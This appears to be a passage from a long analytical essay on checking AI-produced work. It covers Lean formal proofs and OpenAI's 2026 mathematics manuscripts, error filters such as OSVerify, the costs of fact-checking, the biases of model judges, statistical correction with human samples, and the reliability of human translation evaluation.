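So a person's review of the statement isn't a guarantee either, though it is still much less work than reviewing the proof. Writing the formal proof used to take the most work, but models now do much of it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The company's figures cover machine time and leave out the hours mathematicians spend on the statement.

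Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, interesting or fairly credited. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Experts then read nearly 250 pages and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

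### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation.

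The missing 58% could add thousands of hours of checking, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the 372 groups has one main result, and an expert needs 80 hours to check an ordinary proof but only 8 to check a formal statement. Checking all the results would take 29,760 hours with none formalised, about 18,500 with 42% formalised, and 2,976 with all of them formalised.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to OpenAI, an internal audit found the problems (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*), but Infobae credits outside experts.

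Outside checking has been slow and partial. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof. Another mathematician found even reading the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and is concerned about the results without Lean proofs. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

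Unclear writing makes a proof harder to check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If such a proof is in Lean, mathematicians can still rely on the theorem, though they may learn little from the proof. If it isn't, they may have no practical way to check it.

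A Lean file beside a manuscript doesn't always cover the whole result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the release, lists a family of nine manuscripts, only four of which had Lean files, and a result that depends on an outside paper no referee had yet examined. The survey recorded which files were present but did not include running them.

The release is good evidence that formal proof can reduce the work of checking, and that a producer may publish without it. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The others would then have received less publicity, but readers would not have had to work out which manuscripts were verified.

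### Filtering out wrong answers before experts read them

Proofs without a formal version still need expert readers. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it wrote that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". A program can still save experts time by removing some of the wrong proofs first.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built such a filter, called OSVerify. A filter can reject a valid solution (a false rejection) or pass an invalid one to the experts (a false acceptance). False rejections may lose a rare discovery permanently, whereas false acceptances at this stage only waste reading time. Nie and colleagues therefore make verification "one-sided" by setting a low limit, such as 5%, on the share of valid solutions the filter may reject, and they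 try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

OSVerify consists of two language models. The first splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and looks for possible errors in each piece and in the whole. The second classifies each alleged error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to break the proof. OSVerify rejects a proof if the second model classifies any one error as serious often enough over repeated tries.

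The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. When Nie and colleagues had a model judge whole proofs, it ranked a faulty proof as more suspect than a sound one 68% of the time. When it judged specific alleged errors instead, it ranked a serious error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time.

They compared OSVerify with the simpler method of asking the same model 16 times for a verdict on the whole proof and counting the votes. With false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions experts would have to read by an average of 46% over three sets of mathematics problems. Extra training for the second model increased the reduction to 57%.

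The next table applies their rates for research-level problems to an invented batch of 2,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid.

| Filter | Valid proofs kept | Invalid proofs passed to experts | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,900 | 20 |
| Voting | 95 | 1,218 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 95 | 798 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 95 | 716 | 8.5 |

With OSVerify as a filter, experts would read less than half as much, but most of the proofs that reach them would still be wrong, so they would still need to check each one.

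The savings may be smaller in practice, because Nie and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each limit on false rejections using the same solutions they then measured it on. Someone with a new batch of proofs doesn't know which are valid, and would have to estimate the cut-off from earlier ones. The results also depend heavily on the limit. When no false rejections were allowed, one untrained version rejected none of the invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, while the trained version rejected 86%. On the other hand, Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model that checks them.

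With stronger models, OSVerify found a real mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints (not necessarily from the October release). Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a harder case, an attempt to prove a conjecture from 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and another AI system reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof again. In a third project, OSVerify caught a mistake that 12 rounds of AI checks had missed. These cases show that a structured search can find errors that ordinary rereading misses, but they can't show how many errors OSVerify itself missed.

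### Tying each claim to a source

Most prose has no tests or proofs, but a writer can attach a supporting passage to each factual claim. The reader then compares the claim with the passage instead of searching for evidence. Checking a memo with 30 claims takes five hours if each claim takes ten minutes to research, but half an hour if each comes with the right passage and takes one minute to compare.

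The comparison tests only faithfulness to the source, so a misleading text can still score well, especially if the writer left out a better source that contradicts it. In one part of the *VEX-Bench* study, language models rewrote factual news articles to mislead readers. With one method, an AI fact-checker found support for 83% of the claims in the rewritten articles, compared with about 96% in the originals.

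The same study shows how much checking costs when the writer doesn't help. Its researchers had seven language models write misleading articles on 60 topics, from health to finance, with seven methods and in two forms, invented from scratch or rewritten from a real article. That made 5,880 attempts. An AI agent with web search then fact-checked the articles. The average costs per article, in US cents, were as follows:

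| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Fact-checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

Checking cost more than writing for every model, but where it cost over 100 times as much, the main reason was the low price of the writing. The most expensive model cost 33 times as much per article as the cheapest, while the cost of checking varied only between about 15 and 22 cents. If writing gets cheaper still, the ratio of checking cost to writing cost will rise even if checking costs the same.

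These articles were also unusually hard to check, since the models were told to mislead and often put invented experts beside real institutions. A report written honestly, with accurate sources, should cost less to check. Web searches made up 11.46 of the 17.86 cents, and a writer who supplied the right passages would save the checker many of those searches. Even with no searches, checking would cost 6.40 cents, more than four times the average cost of writing.

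The figures also exclude the work of settling claims that required an expert or private data, because the agent could search only public information. For those claims, the 18 cents covered only an attempt at checking, and a person would still have to finish it.

### Which texts meet the conditions

Texts differ in which of the three main conditions they meet:

| Text | Agreed truth | Fast test | Little noise |
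|---|---|---|---|
| Program with thorough tests | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but untested inputs can fail |
| Theorem with a complete Lean proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right |
| Summary with a passage for each claim | Mostly | Fairly | Omissions and slant get through |
| News article without sources | Mostly | No | Depends on what evidence is public |
| Essay | Only for its facts | No | Readers differ on the argument |
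| Strategy or personal advice | Rarely | No | Luck affects the outcome |

Strategic advice is hard to check, even after someone follows it. Suppose a consultant's memo recommends that a bakery chain open shops in Poland. The directors may disagree about whether success means profit or market share, and they will need a few years to find out. If the shops then lose money, the cause may be the memo's advice, the local manager or the price of flour, and the chain can't repeat the expansion enough times to tell which. Personal advice has the same problem, since nobody sees what would have happened if the person had ignored it. Model judges can score such texts quickly, but there is still no known right answer to compare the scores with.

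Many documents combine claims that can be checked quickly with judgments that no test can settle. The memo's figure for the size of the Polish bread market can come with a source, and a program can recalculate the forecast from its assumptions. A reader can check both in minutes and spend the rest of the time on whether the assumptions are sensible and whether the recommendation follows from them.

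Wei's law implies that the part that is hard to check will matter more. If models are easiest to train on tasks that are easy to check, they will improve fastest at the work that least needs human readers. Wei expects AI to be much better at verifiable tasks than at others. A firm could then have near-perfect calculations in every memo and still need an experienced person to decide whether to open in Poland.

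## The view that models can do most of the judging

A language model can read a bakery chain's memo and give an opinion within seconds on whether its advice is good, which a conventional program can't test. Supporters of this view think such opinions are now close enough to human ones for models to do nearly all the scoring. Human readers would check only a small sample to find out how far to trust the model.

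### From prompt to score

To use a model judge, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the user's request, the answer to be judged, the criteria and the form of the verdict, such as a number from 1 to 10. The model replies, often giving its reasons first, and a short program extracts the verdict.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard account of the method and describes three forms. A judge can score one answer at a time, though the scores can shift if a different model is used as the judge. It can also choose between two answers or declare a tie, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Finally, the prompt can include a reference answer. If the reference states that the Oxford group purified penicillin around 1940, the judge only has to compare the Fleming paragraph with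 that statement instead of recalling the history.

An evaluator can also ask a separate question for each rubric item, or have a panel of several models judge the same text. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed such panels, and *WARP* (2026), a paper on systems that represent public opinion, used the majority vote of models from five companies.

The wording of the prompt can substantially change how closely a judge's scores match human ratings. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges came closer to human ratings when they had to explain their scores. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found the opposite on everyday dialogues. When they asked a yes-or-no judge to explain its answers, its correlation with human ratings of content fell from 0.40 to 0.23. Evaluators therefore have to test each prompt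 on the task at hand.

Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by training small models that always give the same text the same scores. The training data was about 540,000 texts scored by GPT-4.1. The models are cheap to run, but they have presumably learned GPT-4.1's mistakes as well.

### Cost, speed and agreement with people

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, using prompts of 1,500 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill). Showing a model every pair in both orders takes 30 million tokens. At the April 2026 prices listed in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), that costs $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $4.50 with GPT-oss 120B, plus a little for the verdicts. A person who takes five minutes per pair would need 833 hours. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from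 21 model judges in five weeks. At five minutes per verdict, people would have needed about 45,000 hours.

Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4's verdicts match people's. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions of a test called MT-Bench. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have pointed out things they had missed, or may just have been persuasive.

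If a model agrees with a person as often as another person does, paying for a second human rater is hard to justify, at least for judging which answer people like. Norman and colleagues tested whether this still holds for newer judges, using the MT-Bench votes and JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts. In the table, order bias is the difference between 50% and the share of wins for one position in the prompt.

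| Judge | Agreement with people's preferences | Agreement with correct verdicts | Order bias (points) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 | $2.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 82.5% | 80.4% | 12.5 | $0.30 |
| GPT-oss 120B (2025) | 83.3% | 85.4% | 3.7 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 | $2.50 |
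| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 | $2.00 |

Model judges' agreement with people's preferences has hardly changed since GPT-4. It may be close to its ceiling, since people don't agree with each other more often than that. But newer models have become much better at recognising correct answers. When *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the test, a judge built on GPT-4o scored only 56.57%, though under a different prompt and scoring rule.

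One ability also predicts the other poorly. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues warn that percentage agreement makes the judges look better than they are, since kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Their percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so much of the disagreement is probably about whether there was a winner.

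### The order of the answers

A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by showing models the same pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24%, because it usually chose whichever answer came first.

Some current judges have almost no order bias on MT-Bench, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated a question. Repeating a question doesn't reveal order bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

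The position bias also depends on the texts being judged. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries, it chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and for 794 of them that was the second position. On formal mathematical proofs, *FormalRewardBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first, 69.7% when it came second, and only 59.8% in both orders. A judge that shows little position bias on chatbot answers may therefore show more on harder material.

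Zheng and colleagues proposed counting a win only if the same answer wins in both presentation orders, and a tie otherwise. Evaluators still do this with recent judges, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did with GPT-5.1. The rule stops position from deciding the winner, but it can discard many verdicts. In *WARP*, 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties, yet Norman and colleagues measured an order bias of only 0.8 points for that model. These results are compatible because, on close pairs, a judge may switch to the first answer about as often as to the second. It would then look unbiased on average even though many of its individual verdicts are unreliable.

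*AgentLens* (2026), which compares programming assistants, averages the two orders instead. Suppose assistant A leads by 4 points when it comes first, and B leads by 1 point when B comes first. A's lead is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 points, and the advantage of coming first is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 points. The tie rule would have discarded A's lead. Both remedies work on current models, but they double the number of readings.

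### Length and confident style

To test for a preference for length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

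That result covers one set of answers and one prompt, and some recent evidence conflicts with it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues on medical answers, in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to other questions.

The usual way to correct for a judge's preference for longer text is to estimate how much length raises its scores and subtract that amount. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this helps only when people don't share the preference. On one set of summaries, people also gave longer ones higher scores, and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. An evaluator therefore needs some human ratings to know whether the correction will help.

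The effect of confident style is harder to test, because someone has to change the style without changing the content. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) comes close to such a test by making one of two answers look as if it cites sources. The DeepSeek and Claude judges always called a tie when both answers were identical and plain, but their verdicts depended on the order of the answers when only one looked cited. An evaluator who tests a judge only on plain text could miss this order effect.

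A plausible wrong answer can also mislead a judge that is able to solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with two answers each, in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, although it could solve some of these problems when asked directly. The number fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they gave it, as a reference, a solution it had written separately. The JudgeBench scores suggest that the best current judges are much harder to mislead this way. A reference still helps only if it is right, and a model that would make the same mistake as the writer can't supply a correct one.

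### Preference for the judge's own writing

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names of the models hidden. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, that model's bias toward its own answer is two places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't look biased merely because it writes well.

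The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, even those whose answers the others ranked low. The 1.22 figure slightly overstates how far each judge moves its own answer up, because doing so also pushes the other seven down and adds some bias to the outside rankings. If all judges are equally biased, each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the measured bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

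Hiding the writers' names does not remove the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. It persisted with and without a rubric. The judges seem to respond to something in the answers themselves.

Other measurements are less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no measurable preference. Some apparent favouritism may also be plain error, because a model that got a hard question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it as well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers the wrong answers of an equally capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.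 Separating error from self-preference matters for explaining the bias, but less for a ranking, since a model that judges itself can get an undeserved advantage from either.

The safest remedy is to have a different model judge the work, or to use a panel of models from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. Changing the judge can have only a small effect on the final result. In *AgentLens*, using a judge from another company changed the scores for two closely matched assistants by about 4% of the full range, and the same assistant still won on average. A panel reduces biases that differ between its members, but it can't remove errors they all share.

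### Cases on which people disagree

Subasic and colleagues hired professional writers to write dialogues, had several language models write the next turn, and asked five people to compare each model's turn with the writer's. They then checked how often a model judge's rating matched the most common human rating.

| How many of the five people gave the same rating | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
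|---|---|---|
| Two | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 63% | 93% |

All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, when GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Model judges are therefore most reliable where people find the decision easy. As systems improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, a judge that did well on earlier pairs may do worse on new ones.

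How an evaluator should handle a hard case depends on why people disagree. If their tastes differ, the model judge can't be wrong in any useful sense, and the evaluator should report the split. But if two of five raters noticed a false dosage and three missed it, the majority is wrong, and so is a judge that agrees with it. An expert can settle such a case, but more lay votes won't.

An evaluator can find some hard cases with little effort by looking for pairs of answers on which a model judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, or on which a panel of model judges disagrees. Experts can then read those pairs, but they also need to read a random sample of the rest, because a whole panel may confidently pass a bad answer.

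Subasic and colleagues got closer to human ratings by combining model judges with simpler measures of similarity. For content, this raised the correlation from 0.40 for the best judge alone to 0.63. But the correlation fell to 0.23 when they applied the same formula to conversations from another collection, so this method also needs new human ratings for each kind of text.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

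An evaluator can correct a judge's average without knowing what causes its errors. Experts read a random sample of the texts, and the evaluator calculates

corrected average = judge's average on all texts + average of (human score − judge's score) on the texts both rated

Suppose a model judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts read 200 of the 10,000 and pass 82% of them, while the judge passes 90% of the same 200. The corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 90 + (82 − 90) = 82%.

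Here the correction gives the same result as the experts' sample alone, because the judge's pass rate was the same on the sample as on the whole set. If the judge had passed only 88% of the 200, the sample would probably have been a little worse than the rest, and the corrected figure would be 90 + (82 − 88) = 84%. The judge's other 9,800 verdicts are useful because they show whether the experts happened to get an unusually good or bad sample.

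*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much human reading this can save. The saving depends on the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human ones. The judge's scores explain a share r² of the variation in the human scores, and only human reading can settle the rest. At best, the number of human labels needed falls to 1 − r² times the original number. If an evaluator would otherwise need 1,000 labels, a correlation of 0.5 can reduce that to 750, 0.7 to 510, and 0.9 to 190. Running the judge on more texts can't reduce the number below this limit. To get the full saving, the evaluator also has to give the judge less weight in the formula when it is less reliable. With the simple version above, a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone.

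A judge can agree with experts most of the time and still have a modest correlation with them. The 200 answers in the example might divide as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 160 | 4 |
| Experts reject | 20 | 16 |

The model judge and the experts agree on 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%, but the correlation between their verdicts is only 0.54. Adding the model's 10,000 verdicts to the 200 expert labels makes the estimate about as precise as one from 280 expert labels alone, and the margin of error shrinks from 5.3 percentage points to 4.5.

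The correction also fixes only the average. In this example the judge passes 20 of the 36 answers that experts reject. About 1,000 of the 9,000 answers it passes are therefore false acceptances, and the corrected figure doesn't show which ones.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another correction, which uses the shares of good and bad answers that a judge passes (98% and 56% in the example). Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's bias can differ greatly from one evaluated model to another, so each new system needs its own human sample to measure these shares.

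### When the judge is no better than the model it judges

Without a correction, even an accurate judge can rank systems wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a system's score by up to 10 percentage points. It can therefore put two systems in the wrong order unless they differ by more than 20 points, and leading models often differ by only two or three.

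A weaker judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks other models by its own answers. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. On those 20, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is the better model.

A human sample can correct this, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human reading the judge saves. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model, r² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many texts it scores.

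Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches every wrong answer and its mistakes are all false alarms, half of the 200 answers it rejects are fine, r² is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels could be cut to about 560. If half of its mistakes are missed errors and half are false alarms, r² is only 0.20, and the evaluator still needs about 800 labels. Better models make it harder to reduce human labeling this way, because a judge's own mistakes soon outnumber the few errors it is supposed to find.

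The theorem applies when both the human and the judge give yes-or-no scores, the human labels come from a random sample, and the correction is right on average. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for the correction above, but not for every method. The theorem also applies to human judges, so lay raters who are right less often than the model can at best double the value of expert labels.

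In their tests with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain from yes-or-no judges was less than twofold even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. The gain was more than twofold only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models people use.

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, each human label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. This can happen when checking is easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reliable reference answer, or when a strong model judges a weak one. A company that uses a small, cheap model for customer service may save a lot of human reading by using a leading model as the judge, but the laboratory that built the leading model can expect to save much less when it tests the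 next one.

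## The view that expert human judgement remains the standard but needs better methods

Correcting a model judge with a human sample only works if the human scores are right. In the earlier example, experts passed 82% of 200 sampled answers and the judge passed 90%. If hurried lay readers had scored the sample and also passed 90%, the correction would have left the result eight points too high. People who regard expert judgement as the standard think many human evaluations have been about as careless as that. They believe skilled readers can still see the differences that matter if researchers choose the right people, show them enough of the text and ask a clear question.

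### Evaluations that nobody could repeat

A 2020 survey by Howcroft and colleagues found more than 200 names for 71 evaluation criteria. If two teams ask evaluators different questions about "fluency" and get different results, they can't tell whether they disagree.

Other researchers have tried to repeat published evaluations. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Belz and colleagues on such attempts. One paper's title refers to a "reproducibility crisis", and the other's lists unresponsive authors and experimental flaws among the reasons the researchers could not assess earlier work.

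The ReproHum project has since had many laboratories repeat published evaluations. One of its reports, *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), cites earlier work on badly chosen raters, including problems with how well they knew the language and understood the task. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a team tried to repeat an evaluation of a program that detects added and missing content in translations. The original evaluation covered German and Chinese, but the team could find skilled annotators only for German.

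These failures are mostly evidence of poor record-keeping and recruitment. They don't show that experts would disagree if two teams asked them the same question about the same texts.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

Researchers in machine translation had to deal with bad human evaluation early, because their systems were among the first to produce fluent text. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as humans did. Teams led by Läubli and Toral disputed the claim the same year after finding that professional translators could still tell human translations from machine ones.

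Translation studies often showed raters single sentences, which hides some errors. Chinese sentences often omit the subject, so "He signed the contract" may look like a perfect translation on its own, but a rater who has the whole article can see that a woman signed it. A Chinese source text that was itself translated from English may also be an unfair test of translating ordinary Chinese.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) examined how much the raters and the procedure affect the result. They mixed human translations with entries from the 2020 contest at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors with the whole document in view, and three of them read each segment, usually a sentence. Errors added points to a segment's score, so lower scores were better. A major error added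 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a hopelessly garbled segment scored 25. A segment with one major mistranslation, one minor awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and a separate group of professionals both rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows where each human translation ranked among the ten competing versions (nine in the contest's own Chinese ranking).

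| Human translation | WMT's own ranking | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers' error is clearest in the paraphrased version, for which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

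The crowd and one group of professionals used the same scale, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the raters. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave only one, but extra ratings reduce only random error and wouldn't remove a preference for literal translation. Error marking gave nearly the same ranking as the professionals' simple scale. Hiring professionals therefore helped more in telling human from machine translations than having them mark errors did.

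Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' error marks as the standard and judge other methods by how closely they match those marks. If crowd workers valued something else in a translation, their ratings would look worse by definition. The second group of professionals reached similar rankings independently and by a simpler method, which makes this less of a problem, but they had the same kind of training.

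The study also found that most of the automatic metrics in the contest matched the professionals' rankings better than the contest's own human scores did, which is a reason not to trust an evaluation just because humans did it.

### Translation evaluation in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 professionals no longer always preferred the human translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on human judgements for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked errors as minor or major and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. This was time-consuming, with the 7,524 judgements for English to Chinese taking about 200 hours at the average speed.

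The human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included one, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. The gap varied greatly by language. In Icelandic the human translation scored 87.5 and the best machine 77.6, while in Russian the human translation scored 70.5 and the best machine 83.4. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations, though done by professionals, did not get the level of editing that a published book or a sworn document may get, and that annotators may simply have liked the machines' style.

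These results make human translations less useful as a standard, but the results still depend on human judgement. People can recognise a better translation than they could write, just as a music critic can recognise a better performance than she could give. WMT (2026) planned to use machine translations, either corrected by people or selected by programs, as the references for its 2026 contest on automatic scoring, but still to test the automatic scores against human ones.

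The human judgements also corrected a serious error in the automatic scores, which had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. Human annotators ranked it much lower in several pairs, including between eighth and twelfth for Japanese. Its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this explains the discrepancy.

But the human scores were uneven too, with correlations between annotators ranging from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. A researcher with translation experience examined the marks for Serbian, where the correlation was a respectable 0.57. She found that annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also marked every word of some passages as wrong because the text was in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and given those passages anywhere from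 10 to 90 points.

Error marking can also miss a translation's strengths. The fiction passages got the highest scores in the contest, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because a translation can lose the author's voice without containing any errors. The researcher who examined the Serbian texts therefore also marked "rewards", passages that depart from the original's wording but keep its meaning and sound completely natural.

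More recent work has improved the procedure. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge several Japanese translations of the same text side by side. With three translations on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two people's scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. However, the translators marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough reading. A translation also scored slightly lower when a better one was shown beside it.

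In the three-translation version, the human translation scored 81.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.2. WMT's annotators had ranked the human translation first for Japanese, by 89.2 to 85.8. Zouhar and colleagues recruited their own annotators and used only part of WMT's material, leaving out the fiction. When human and machine translations score this closely, changing the annotators or the texts may be enough to reverse their order.

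How carefully a team runs a procedure may matter more than its design. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of judgements on the same eight systems. WMT's original marks could not separate seven of the eight. When the researchers ran the same type of error marking themselves, they could separate the systems into six groups, and their new procedure raised that to seven. Most of the improvement therefore came before they changed the procedure. More groups don't prove that the order is right, since raters who share a preference can separate systems consistently. In this study too, machine translations scored higher than the human reference on accuracy.

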